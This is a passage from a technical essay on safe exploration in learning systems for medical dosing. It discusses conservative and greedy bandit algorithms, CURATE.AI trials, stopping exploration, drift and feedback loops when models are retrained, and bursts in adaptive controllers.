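Data from the medium dose cannot justify its own first use, so the justification has to come from somewhere else. The simplest source is outside knowledge, such as an earlier trial. But a fallback that was safe in a trial may not be safe for frailer patients. Suppose the clinic believes that the low dose has a toxicity of 0.05, but the figure for its own patients is 0.25. The pessimistic cost of the fallback will then stay above the midpoint, so OptPess-LP will keep giving everyone the unsafe low dose, however many reactions it records.

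Slack below the limit also leaves room to explore. If the low dose causes reactions in 5 per cent of patients, the clinic could give almost one patient in six an unknown dose and keep the average chance of a reaction within 0.20, even if the unknown dose harmed everyone. Liaw and Plaut point out that work of this kind generally assumes that the fallback has a known amount of slack and that the harm from any single step is bounded. The clinic's arithmetic counts a toxic reaction as 1 at most, but a fatal heparin overdose doesn't fit that scale, because no number of well-treated patients makes up for it.

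When treatments can vary by small amounts, a system can explore by departing slightly from the fallback, without a lottery between treatments. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) describes an algorithm that mixes a known baseline treatment with a little of an exploratory one. The algorithm must keep the expected benefit at or above a minimum, which has to be somewhat lower than what the baseline guarantees. Khezeli and Bitar call the difference an exploration budget. As the algorithm learns, it finds mixtures that are better than the baseline and explores from those. It uses the treatment it currently estimates to be best only when that treatment is safe, and even then it sometimes explores instead so that it keeps learning fast enough.

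The algorithm could not explore at all if its loss budget were zero. Khezeli and Bitar hope that a safety guarantee at every step will help bring bandit methods into clinical trials, but some patients may have to bear the loss that the budget allows.

Their algorithm also assumes that the effect of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of the separate effects, which is false when drugs interact or when the response to a dose is curved. A correct assumption about the shape of the response can spare patients from an untested dose. Suppose pharmacologists are sure that moving up one dose at most triples the chance of toxicity. The clinic can then permit the medium dose once it has shown that the low dose's chance of toxicity is below about 0.067. Showing this takes around 460 patients, all on the low dose. They face less risk, but about 70 fewer of them benefit than would have on the medium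 dose.

A wrong assumption can defeat the guarantee. Suppose the three doses are evenly spaced and the clinic assumes that toxicity rises in a straight line. From toxicities of 0.05 at the low dose and 0.15 at the middle dose, it would predict 0.25 at the high dose, where the true toxicity is 0.35. The clinic would still reject the high dose if the limit were 0.20, but with a limit of 0.30, which some cancer trials use, it would approve this unsafe dose before anyone had taken it.

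### Protecting the average patient

Conservative bandits, which follow the kind of rule that Xu and colleagues criticised, offer a weaker form of protection that is easier to provide. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, require that after every round t the system's total expected loss satisfy

L₁ + … + Lₜ ≤ (1 + α)(B₁ + … + Bₜ)

where Lᵢ is the expected loss from the system's choice in round i, Bᵢ is the loss the baseline would have had, and α is the extra loss that the owner will tolerate.

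In each round, the algorithm predicts the loss from every action and draws one at random, giving actions with higher predicted losses a lower probability. It then adds a margin for error to the total predicted loss so far and uses the baseline instead if the result exceeds the budget. The method works with neural networks, whereas earlier conservative algorithms needed simpler models.

Deb and colleagues' baseline is a policy a company already runs, and they assume its expected losses are known because the company has plenty of data. A hospital may know how standard care performs on average but is less likely to know how it performs for each kind of patient.

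Suppose the clinic counts toxic reactions as losses, uses the medium dose as its baseline and sets α at 0.1. The rule then allows an average toxicity of up to 0.165. After 400 patients on the medium dose, the expected number of reactions is six below the limit. If the system knew the probabilities exactly, it could then give the high dose to 32 patients in a row without breaking the rule. After 4,000 patients on the medium dose, it could give the high dose to more than 300 in a row.

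Khezeli and Bitar show that a system that meets a suitable limit on every decision also meets this kind of cumulative limit, but the reverse does not hold.

### Declining to act

To avoid irreversible errors, Liaw and Plaut propose letting the system decline to act. Their learner sees the facts of a case and either abstains, which always scores 0, or follows an existing policy, which scores at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. They assume that the policy works well on familiar cases and that similar cases have similar outcomes, so expected harm can grow only gradually as cases become less familiar.

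There are two proven limits on safe exploration. If very unusual cases are common enough, a learner that always acts on its first case can have infinite expected regret. Most standard bandit algorithms run this risk because they begin by trying every action. And if all cases are far from familiar ones, no learner can do well, because it has nowhere safe to gather evidence.

Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar cases and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small bins and keeps a running average of the results in each. It acts in a bin until even an optimistic estimate for that bin is negative, and then abstains there permanently.

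Inside the region, the algorithm assumes an untested bin is safe until evidence shows otherwise, so the early patients in a bad bin are harmed. The region is supposed to be small enough that mistakes within it are bad but not catastrophic. Its radius grows with the logarithm of the planned number of cases, so what counts as catastrophic depends on how long the system will run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this as a limitation.

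The algorithm also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients and two facts about each, the recommended settings divide the trusted region into about 4,700 bins. Patients would cluster in some bins, but there would never be enough evidence to rule out many of the others. Each additional fact about the patients makes this problem worse.

If hospital software abstains from recommending a treatment for a patient with sepsis, the patient still needs one. The fallback is a doctor, whose decisions carry their own risks. The model's score of zero for abstaining fits best where ordinary care is good and readily available.

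### CURATE.AI and the doses physicians accept

CURATE.AI, a dosing program developed at the National University of Singapore, uses a much simpler kind of confinement. Physicians set a range of acceptable doses, and the program tries doses within it. It uses data from one patient only, and assumes that the response R to a dose c of a single drug follows a quadratic curve:

R = x₀ + x₁c + yc²

The developers arrived at this equation from earlier work with neural networks. *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer*, a review, says the program is not a conventional AI platform. The equation has three unknown coefficients, so the program needs results from at least three different doses.

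*Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* (Tan, Teo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol for a pilot trial in patients with advanced solid tumours. The trial was to start with ten participants taking capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug, in three-week cycles. An AI program first recommends "calibration-intent" doses to measure how each patient responds, using a tumour marker, a substance in the blood that tracks the cancer. Each cycle gives one data point, so calibration takes at least nine weeks. The program then fits a curve to these data and recommends the dose it predicts will work best, updating the curve after each cycle.

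Every recommended dose must be between 50 and 100 per cent of the standard dose, and the physician can narrow that range for an individual patient. After certain serious toxic reactions, the next recommended dose must be lower. The physician makes the final decision on every dose.

This range protects patients from overdoses much better than from underdoses. Exploration can only lower the dose from the standard one, so the main risk is that a patient with advanced cancer spends a cycle on a dose that is too weak. Tan and colleagues argue that higher doses are not always more effective and that many patients tolerate full-dose capecitabine poorly. Even so, nobody knows in advance whether the lower dose will be strong enough for a particular patient.

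Whether calibration counts as exploration depends on whether the program's estimates or the physicians' are used to rank doses. The program clearly chooses calibration-intent doses to learn from them. But exploring also means passing over a higher-ranked action, and the program cannot yet rank doses because it has no curve. The physicians can, and would otherwise prescribe the dose they rank highest. If a patient gets a lower dose than that so that the program can fit its curve, that is exploration from the patient's standpoint. Once the program has a curve and recommends the best dose on it, it is a greedy system that updates.

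The published case of one PRECISE participant shows both stages. In *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient*, Blasiak, Tan and colleagues (2024) followed an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer for two years. He took ibrutinib in daily doses of 140, 280 or 420 mg. His physicians chose the dose for the first cycle because they considered only one dose suitable, and the program recommended doses for the next two cycles for calibration. Over those three cycles, he received between 62 and 92 per cent of the standard amount.

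Later, a COVID-19 infection interrupted his treatment, and the program recommended one more dose for recalibration. The doctors then narrowed the range because he had nosebleeds. Near the end, they judged that he could tolerate more and overrode the program's recommendation. Here the doctors widened the permitted set, whereas in the optimistic-pessimistic algorithms the software widens it as evidence accumulates.

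The physicians considered the program relevant in 23 of 26 cycles and accepted 22 of its 23 recommendations. The man's anaemia improved, and the level of the abnormal protein that marks the disease fell by 11 per cent, which counts as stable disease because the fall was too small for even a minor response. From the fourteenth cycle, the program mostly recommended the standard dose, adjusted for what he could tolerate. The case shows that physicians can run this kind of exploration within a narrow range, but with one patient and no comparison group, it can't show that the exploration improved his outcome.

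A quadratic curve fits any three points at three different doses perfectly, so the first curve can't show whether a quadratic is the right shape. *AI-assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact* (Gan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with invented data in which the curve is U-shaped after three days, with its lowest point at 3.25 mg, but becomes an upside-down U after the fourth.

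The real data came from 127 patients who had taken warfarin in 2018. The team used each patient's past doses and clotting tests to predict the next test result, using either a quadratic or a straight line. About 61 per cent of the quadratic predictions and 62 per cent of the straight-line predictions came within 20 per cent of the true result. Compared on the same tests, the straight line was significantly more accurate, which casts doubt on the assumed quadratic shape, at least for this drug.

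Gan and colleagues also estimated how often patients would have been in the target range if the program had chosen their doses, and found no significant difference from the physicians' results. This estimate favours the program because, in some cases where a patient had missed the range, they counted a success if the program's own curve included a dose that should have worked. The study was retrospective, so the program could not choose doses or explore.

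Physicians seem willing to consider such a system under certain conditions. Vijayakumar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 12 people who knew CURATE.AI, including two medical students. The interviewees were generally positive, but they wanted trial evidence and insisted that the doctor have the final say. One called for separate trials of each drug regimen. All of them came from the university that developed CURATE.AI or from its hospital, so doctors elsewhere may be more sceptical.

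How doctors treat a stable patient may matter more than what they say in interviews. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the dosing program CURATE.AI in outpatient clinics between February 2022 and October 2023. The researchers hoped for 40 participants but recruited 18, of whom 13 completed the study. To calibrate the program, they searched each patient's records from the previous six months for different doses and responses, then scheduled up to four visits to fill the gaps.

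Only three of the 18 patients reached the active phase, in which the program recommended doses. Most patients' blood pressure or blood sugar was already under control, so their doses rarely changed, and the physicians were reluctant to alter a treatment that was working. Tablets also came in only a few strengths. Two of the three patients received usable recommendations. For one, the physician prescribed the recommended dose of a blood-pressure drug at all four visits. For the other, who took insulin, the program recommended a higher dose than the physician chose at three of four visits.

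The pilot limited every recommendation to standard dosing ranges, so it had a set of safe doses from the start. It failed at calibration because the physicians had no clinical reason to use a wider range of those doses, and the study design did not include varying doses just to learn from the results.

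## Whether exploration can be switched off after a training phase

CURATE.AI varies a patient's dose for a few cycles and then recommends the best dose on the fitted curve. The third premise of the case for stopping extends that plan to learning systems in general, which would explore during a training phase and then stop exploring. The premise is most likely to hold when nothing changes after training, so this section first assumes that the drug, the patients and the clinic's practice stay the same.

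### Explore, then commit

The simplest version, known as explore-then-commit, gives each action to a fixed number of people and uses the one that did best from then on. Suppose the three-dose clinic gives each dose to 50 patients. It rules out any dose with an observed toxicity above 0.20, which means more than ten reactions, and from then on uses whichever remaining dose helped the most people.

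On average, the high dose produces 17 or 18 reactions in 50 patients. It has a 1.6 per cent chance of producing ten or fewer and passing. The medium dose produces seven or eight on average, but it has a 12 per cent chance of producing 11 or more and failing. Even if the medium dose passes, there is a 6 per cent chance that the low dose happens to help more people in the trial and so ranks higher on benefit.

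Freezing on the high dose would put all 1,000 patients over the limit each year. Freezing on the low dose, which is much more likely, would help 150 fewer people a year.

| Patients per dose in training | High dose passes | Medium dose fails | System ends on the low dose | Average loss per later year (patients helped) | High doses given in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 12% | 17% | 26 | 50 |
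| 100 | 0.1% | 7% | 8% | 12 | 100 |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 2% | 2% | 3 | 200 |

With 50 patients per dose, the high dose both passes and looks the most effective about 1.2 per cent of the time. Averaged over many such clinics, that is 12 high doses per clinic per year after training, fewer than the 17 from a system that explores at random with 5 per cent of its patients forever. But the exploring system gives about 17 high doses in every clinic, while the average of 12 comes from roughly one clinic in 85 giving the high dose to everyone.

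The high dose is also an easy case because it is far over the limit, but a dose with a true toxicity of 0.25 would pass the test 26 per cent of the time. The clinic could set a stricter test, such as requiring the 95 per cent upper bound on toxicity to be no higher than 0.20, which allows at most five reactions in 50 patients. The high dose would then almost never pass, but the medium dose would fail 78 per cent of the time.

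The training phase should be longer if the system will run for longer, because committing to the wrong action leaves every later patient worse off. Bastani and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind typically try each action about √T times, where T is the planned number of patients. A clinic planning for 10,000 patients would give each dose to about 100 of them.

### Updating after training

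A system that keeps updating after the training phase will usually soon drop a high dose that passed by luck, but updating doesn't help if the medium dose failed. Nobody receives that dose any more, so its record stays at 11 reactions in 50 patients. Updating can also remove a medium dose that passed the first test, because one unlucky run later is enough to drop it permanently. If the system drops a dose as soon as its running toxicity rate exceeds 0.20, it will eventually lose the medium dose about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if it freezes after training. Updating without exploring therefore protects patients from the high dose but makes the clinic more likely to get stuck on the low one. A more lenient rule would keep the medium dose more often, but it would also keep toxic doses for longer.

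Researchers call getting stuck on a wrong action like this "incomplete learning". Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, studied a controller that sets an input, observes a noisy response, re-estimates the relationship between them and sets the next input as if the new estimate were exact. Engineers call this "certainty-equivalence control", and it is the greedy rule for choices that vary continuously. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Lai and Robbins with first showing that such a controller can fail to learn, which disproved an earlier conjecture.

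Keskin and Zeevi prove that, with positive probability, a greedy controller's estimates converge to what they call an uninformative fixed point, where its choices no longer produce evidence about the parameter it has got wrong. Some runs therefore fail and never recover, however much data they collect, though the result doesn't mean that every greedy controller fails.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, show the same problem for a seller who always charges the price that looks best. An example with invented numbers shows how the trap closes. Suppose average weekly sales are 100 − 5p at price p. The best price is 10, which brings in 500 a week.

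1. The seller tries a price of 9. Average sales at that price are 55, but in a poor week the seller sells 50.
2. The seller tries 15. Average sales are 25, but in a good week the seller sells 30.
3. The straight line through these two points is 80 − 3.33p, which makes 12 look like the best price, with predicted sales of 40.
4. The seller charges 12. True average sales at that price are 100 − 60 = 40, exactly as predicted.

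From then on, each week's sales match the wrong line, apart from noise. The seller becomes more certain about sales at a price of 12 but learns almost nothing about how sales respond to price, and keeps earning 480 a week. A dosing program that fits a curve and always gives the dose the curve predicts is best could get stuck the same way.

den Boer and Zwart's remedy is a small amount of forced variation. Their policy forbids prices too close to the average of past prices, and the forbidden band narrows as data accumulate. In the example, the average is 12, so the seller would have to try something like 11. Sales there average 45, but the wrong line predicts 43, and over enough weeks the difference would reveal the mistake. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a controller can also improve its accuracy by limiting how much of its past data it uses, without any forced exploration.

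*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes a version of the trap in online advertising. A retailer that bids zero gets no clicks and so can't improve its estimates, but one positive bid is enough to restart learning. A dose that nobody takes also produces no data, but giving it to one patient would help less, because a single yes-or-no outcome adds very little to a record of 50. Greedy bidding works well in that study as long as changes in stock and remaining time keep switching the bid between zero and a positive amount. A clinic would need a similar source of variation, most obviously the differences among its patients.

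### When varied patients do the exploring

Bastani and colleagues worked out when patients vary enough for a greedy system to learn. They describe each patient by a list of features X and assume that the average benefit of a treatment is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights for each treatment. Their condition, called covariate diversity, is that for every possible list of weights u,

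λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing line, where a weighted sum of their features, with weights u, is zero. E averages over patients, and λ_min measures how much the remaining patients vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition requires the patients on each side of the line to vary in every direction, whatever the weights.

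A greedy system with two treatments divides patients in this way. The vector u is the difference between the two sets of estimated weights, so patients on one side of the line get the first treatment and everyone else gets the second. Even if the estimates are badly wrong and the line is in the wrong place, covariate diversity guarantees each treatment at least a fixed share of the patients, and those patients vary enough for the system to learn the true weights and correct the line.

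From this, Bastani and colleagues prove that with two treatments and a varied patient population, a greedy system's regret grows no faster than log T. The proof also requires some standard assumptions, including a limit on how many patients sit very close to the true dividing line. No algorithm can do better than log T in general, so forced exploration doesn't improve that rate in this setting. The part of the bound that grows with log T is proportional to 1/λ₀², so halving λ₀ quadruples that part.

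The argument fails with three treatments because each treatment is then given only to patients for whom it looks better than both of the others. Those patients lie in the overlap of two half-spaces, which may be tiny or empty, and covariate diversity guarantees nothing about such overlaps.

The condition also fails if the model has an intercept, a fixed amount by which a treatment is better or worse for everybody. An unlucky start can then make one treatment look worse for every patient, and a greedy system will stop using it. Ruling out intercepts is a serious restriction in medicine, because a model without one predicts the same benefit from every treatment for a patient whose features are all zero, so it can't represent a drug that is better by a fixed amount for everyone. The three-dose clinic fails on both counts, since it has three doses and the benefit of each dose is the same for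 every patient.

Outside these conditions, greedy learning still succeeds some of the time. Bastani and colleagues show that their guaranteed chance of success is higher when outcomes are less noisy, there are fewer treatments, the inferior treatments are worse by a wider margin, and the system starts with more randomly assigned patients. The benefit of starting with more randomly assigned patients favours a training phase, as long as the system keeps updating afterwards.

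An algorithm that needs no forced exploration is not necessarily greedy. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (Li, Yang and Narisetty, 2020) proves that random variation in features can remove the need for forced sampling, even when there are more features than patients. But the paper's algorithm still adds a bonus to uncertain actions. Its model also assumes that all actions share one set of weights, so an outcome under one action provides evidence about all of them.

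### Greedy until a test fails

A hospital usually won't know in advance whether its patients are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and checks whether that is working:

1. For the first t₀ patients, it always gives the treatment with the highest estimated benefit.
2. After that, it checks each treatment's record following every patient, by measuring how much the people who received the treatment vary in the direction in which they vary least.
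3. If this measure falls below λ₀t/4 for any treatment, where t is the number of patients so far, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced exploration.

The check depends on who received each treatment, not on how they fared, so it can detect a treatment that the system is neglecting even when every outcome matches the predictions. With two treatments and covariate diversity, it rarely triggers a switch. If some treatment is worse than another for every patient, it always triggers one eventually, because a good system gives that treatment to fewer and fewer people. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could then decide whether to explore the neglected treatment or abandon it. Greedy-First has no safety limit of its own, and in the clinic the check would always flag the high dose, so the clinic should apply the check only to permitted doses.

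They tested the idea in simulations with two actions and three features, each with 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. When the features satisfied covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm beat all the exploring ones, and Greedy-First never switched to forced exploration. When they added an intercept, the greedy algorithm got stuck in some runs, which made its average regret grow in proportion to time, and Greedy-First did best. Greedy-First switched in 69 of the 1,000 runs in one version of this test and in 139 in another, where the competing algorithms had less accurate prior information.

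They also used four sets of patient data. The greedy algorithm and Greedy-First did best on the brain-recording and eye-movement data. On recordings of fetal heart rate, the greedy algorithm got stuck and Greedy-First did best.

In the warfarin data, which are the most relevant to dosing, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret of any method but never gave anyone the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, and the score weighted every wrong dose equally, so ignoring those patients added less regret than learning to recognise them would have. Greedy-First detected that it had too little data on the high dose and began exploring, but it scored worse over the number of patients available. Bastani and colleagues expect that it would have overtaken the greedy algorithm with more patients. They add that the greedy algorithm would do badly if mistakes in high-dose patients were weighted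 more heavily. Those mistakes arguably should be for a blood thinner, because too low a dose can lead to a stroke.

### What 500 datasets show

Greedy algorithms did better than the theory might suggest in the largest comparison of greedy and exploring algorithms, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018). The study used public datasets in which every example has a known correct category. The algorithm was given an example, chose a category and was told only whether the choice was correct, as if the category were a treatment and its correctness the outcome.

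Bastani and colleagues cite this work as finding that the greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. The later version, which has 533 datasets, more cautiously describes the greedy algorithm as a surprisingly close second to RegCB, a method that chooses the action with the best plausible outcome. The table gives the number of datasets on which the greedy algorithm did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

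| Greedy compared with | Standard settings, 330 datasets | Settings tuned to each dataset, 530 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB (optimistic) | −7 | −30 |
| Cover-NU (randomises among the choices of several good policies) | +10 | −93 |
| ε-greedy (random choices at a fixed rate) | +54 | +58 |

The comparison is strong evidence against exploring completely at random, which lost to the greedy algorithm in both columns. It is weaker evidence against exploring at all, and the result depends on details that shouldn't matter. Scoring a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, instead of −1 and 0, doesn't change which action is best, but with standard settings it widened the greedy algorithm's deficit against RegCB from 7 datasets to 64. The mix of datasets also helped the greedy algorithm, since 404 of the 525 in the main collection had only two actions, the case most favorable to it in theory.

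The study by Bietti and colleagues did not measure safety. In nearly all the datasets, every wrong answer carried the same penalty, so a fatal overdose of heparin would have counted as one misclassified example. The researchers set no safety limit and did not count the worst errors. They also shuffled the data and kept conditions constant, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

They also found that greedy systems have another drawback, which a clinic would notice only later. Engineers often want to use a system's old records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. That works well if the system chose at random with known probabilities, but a greedy system's records contain nothing about the actions it did not take. Random exploration did badly in the main comparison but produced some of the most useful records for this purpose.

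### Exploring only where it could change the decision

A system can also let exploration fade as its questions are answered, without either a fixed schedule or a cut-off date. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, compare this approach with forced exploration in theory. Their setting is an app that recommends one health activity a day, or none, and observes whether the patient does it. They model the patient's willingness to take part, x, as

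xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + c·dₜ + noise

where u records what the app recommended and d whether the patient did it. A recommendation can be a burden even if the patient ignores it, and following one can be tiring or habit-forming. The app has to learn a, b and c for each patient.

Forced exploration makes a fixed share of recommendations random in every block of days. Pulick and colleagues prove that this identifies the whole model, with errors that shrink like 1/√T. But the random recommendations never stop, so regret grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, adds a bonus for uncertainty and explores only where a better policy might still exist. Its regret grows roughly like √T. It stops exploring an activity once the data show that recommending it can't be the best choice, so it doesn't learn every parameter precisely.

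UCB-BOLD was tested on 100 synthetic patients. Their characteristics came from a model fitted to a trial of 16 people, in which an app prompted office workers to stand up or take a short walk. Over 730 simulated days, UCB-BOLD's regret among the worst-served 5 per cent of patients was about 30 per cent of what random recommendations would produce, compared with 66 per cent for the next-best method. But often 30 to 40 per cent of patients did about as well under a simple policy that always recommended the same activity or ignored future effects.

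The simulations don't isolate the effect of exploration. No competing method combined the same patient model with a forced schedule, so UCB-BOLD's lead may come from planning ahead. The synthetic patients also followed the type of model that the algorithm assumes, and the simulations had no safety limit. The mathematical contrast between the two kinds of exploration is more reliable and applies to any long-running system. Random exploration at a fixed rate keeps making patients somewhat worse off after it has stopped being useful.

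### When switching off is sound

The clinic can apply the same idea to each dose separately. After 50 patients, a typical result for the high dose is a toxicity of about 0.35, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.23 to 0.49. The whole range is above the limit, so the clinic can stop giving that dose. A medium dose with 11 reactions in 50 patients has a range of about 0.13 to 0.35. It has failed the test, but its toxicity could still be well below 0.20, so dropping it then would end exploration before the clinic knew whether the dose was too toxic.

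If the clinic gave the medium dose to another 100 patients, there would be an 89 per cent chance that the dose's overall observed reaction rate would fall back to 0.20 or below. But the dose might really be too toxic. If its true toxicity were 0.25, the clinic could expect about five more reactions among those 100 patients than the limit allows. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe a reaction is. If reactions were fatal, the clinic would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

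The number of patients still to come also matters. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show that it is sometimes best to stop before learning the truth, even after fully accounting for the value of information. Extending training from 50 to 100 patients per dose helps about five fewer people than giving all the extra patients the medium dose would. Afterwards, the better choice of dose helps about 14 more people a year on average, which makes up for the initial loss after about 360 more patients. A clinic can therefore reasonably stop early if it expects to replace the drug in three months, but not if it will use the drug for ten years. The longer training would also give the high dose to 50 more people, unless the clinic drops that dose as soon as the data rule it out.

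If a system stops exploring but keeps updating, patients must continue to receive every treatment that might still be best. The proof that variety among patients can ensure this covers only two treatments with no fixed difference between them. With more treatments or a fixed difference, the clinic needs to check how much data each permitted treatment is getting, as Greedy-First does, and someone must be able to turn exploration back on.

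That check is still needed when results are good. A clinic that stopped exploring and kept giving the low dose would predict that 500 of its 1,000 patients will benefit and 50 will have a toxic reaction, and it would see roughly those results each year. Its records would not show that it could have helped another 150 people.

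## When patients and conditions change after exploration has stopped

A clinic that ended its training phase on the right dose can safely stop exploring for as long as that dose stays right. The fourth premise of the case for stopping is that the dose will stay right, or that the system can adjust to any change without exploring. Engineers call such changes drift, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others.

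### What the clinic's records would show

Suppose the three-dose clinic has stopped exploring and gives all 1,000 patients a year the medium dose.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the clinic's own records |
|---|---|---|
| The dose in use gets worse | Tablets from a new supplier dissolve faster, and the medium dose's toxicity rises from 0.15 to 0.30 | 300 toxic reactions a year instead of 150 |
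| A dose not in use gets better | An antidote to a side effect that only the high dose causes cuts that dose's toxicity from 0.35 to 0.10 | None |
| The mix of patients changes | Frail patients, with a toxicity of 0.35 on the medium dose against 0.10 for everyone else, grow from a fifth of the total to half | 225 toxic reactions a year instead of 150 |

Simple monitoring catches the problem with the tablets. If the clinic counts reactions in every batch of 100 patients and raises an alarm at 25 or more, the alarm goes off falsely for 0.6 per cent of batches at the old toxicity and correctly for 89 per cent at the new one. Each batch takes about five weeks and, at the new toxicity, includes about ten more reactions than the limit allows.

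A greedy system that updates after every patient could respond much more slowly. If it has data on 5,000 earlier patients and weights all patients equally, its running estimate of the reaction rate won't pass 0.20 until another 2,500 people have taken the new tablets. By then, two and a half years will have passed and patients will have had 250 more reactions than the limit allows. To respond sooner, the system has to give older data less weight.

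Monitoring and updating cannot reveal the antidote's effect, because nobody takes the high dose. Each year the clinic misses the chance to help 50 more patients and prevent 50 toxic reactions. A system that still gave 5 per cent of its patients a random dose would collect 25 outcomes on the high dose in 18 months. The shrinking 50/t schedule described earlier suits stable conditions, but by a clinic's eleventh year it has almost stopped exploring, and the clinic would need about 35 years to collect 25 outcomes.

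A change in the mix of patients does not change how any of them responds to the drug, and the remedy depends on what data the system has about each patient. If frailty is not among its inputs, the system will detect average toxicity above the 0.20 limit and withdraw the medium dose from everyone. About 75 fewer of the 500 robust patients will then benefit each year, although their toxicity was only half the limit. The frail patients were already over the limit before the mix changed, but the average did not show it.

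Reports differ on how much drift hospitals see. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had changed, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024) found that the clinical risk models they examined stayed robust across the years, with no loss of performance or surge in alerts during the pandemic. Both reports concern models that predict a patient's risk, which can be checked against every patient's outcome. The outcomes of untried treatments are not observed, so even a perfect record of predicting risk would be little evidence about whether those treatments have improved.

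### Retraining on outcomes the system has changed

Updating can also be dangerous when the system's advice changes the outcomes it later learns from. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without extra care. A model alerts the doctors, who save 20 of the 40, so the hospital's records show 20 deaths per 100. A model retrained on those records estimates the risk at 20 per cent. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30 per cent, the alerts stop and deaths return to 40 per 100.

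Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, one in Boston and one in New York. They call a death that an alert prevents a "label inversion", because the record then shows the opposite of what the model predicted. To test retraining, they divided intensive-care admissions into ten periods:

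1. They trained a model on one period to predict death.
2. They simulated its use in the next period by changing a fixed share of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals.
3. They retrained the model with those changes in place, and repeated the process.

Every model's alarm threshold was set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, and the models were compared on specificity, the share of survivors for whom a model correctly raised no alarm. In the mildest case, where alerts prevented only 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions had changed nothing. That means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

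Part of this drop may come from another assumption in the simulation, that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk would die because staff neglected them. If fewer than about 9 per cent of patients die, this assumption changes more records than the prevented deaths do in the mildest case. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect. In the published version of the study, models lost 9 to 39 per cent of their specificity after one retraining, and HealthDay (2023) summarises the study as finding no universally effective way to update them.

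Freezing a model doesn't fully protect it, because acting on other models' predictions also changes its patients. In a second simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury and later trained one to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When the kidney alerts worked half the time, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. In a third simulation, two fixed models ran side by side, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. When doctors acted on three-quarters of the predictions, the share of death predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

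A hospital can leave treated patients out of the retraining data, or mark them so the model can distinguish them. In the simulations, these measures helped but did not fully restore specificity. They also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

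The three-dose clinic largely avoids this problem because it stores each outcome with the dose that produced it. The risk model's data doesn't link outcomes to treatments, so a patient who recovers because of treatment looks the same as one who was only mildly ill. Randomly withholding some alerts would show the untreated risk, but no doctor would accept that for a patient with a 40 per cent chance of dying. Withholding them is easier to defend for patients near the alarm threshold, where the value of an alert is in doubt.

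### Controllers that go wrong while the patient is stable

Control engineers met a more violent failure in the 1980s, in controllers that re-estimate the system they control as they run. It needs no outside change beyond an ordinary disturbance. Take an invented infusion pump that models a drug's effect y as

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ

where u is the infusion rate. The true values of a and b are both 0.5, the target effect is 1, and the pump sets whatever rate its current estimates say will reach the target at the next step.

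1. The patient is stable, with an effect of 1 at a rate of 1. Each reading confirms that a + b = 1, which is as true of 0.9 and 0.1 as it is of 0.5 and 0.5.
2. The pump discounts old data, so it gradually loses the early readings that told these possibilities apart. Noise then pushes its estimates to a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. It still sets a rate of 1, so nothing looks wrong.
3. A small disturbance raises the effect to 1.1. The correct response is to lower the rate to 0.9, but the pump lowers it to 0.1.
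4. The effect falls to 0.6. If the estimates haven't caught up, the pump raises the rate to 4.6 and the effect jumps to 2.6.
5. These swings are highly informative. The estimates return to roughly the right values, the patient settles and the drift begins again.

Engineers call step 4 a burst. They prevent it by requiring persistent excitation, which means that the inputs and readings must keep varying enough to identify every coefficient. With φₜ standing for the pair (yₜ, uₜ), every stretch of m readings must satisfy

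λ_min( Σ φₜφₜᵀ ) ≥ α > 0

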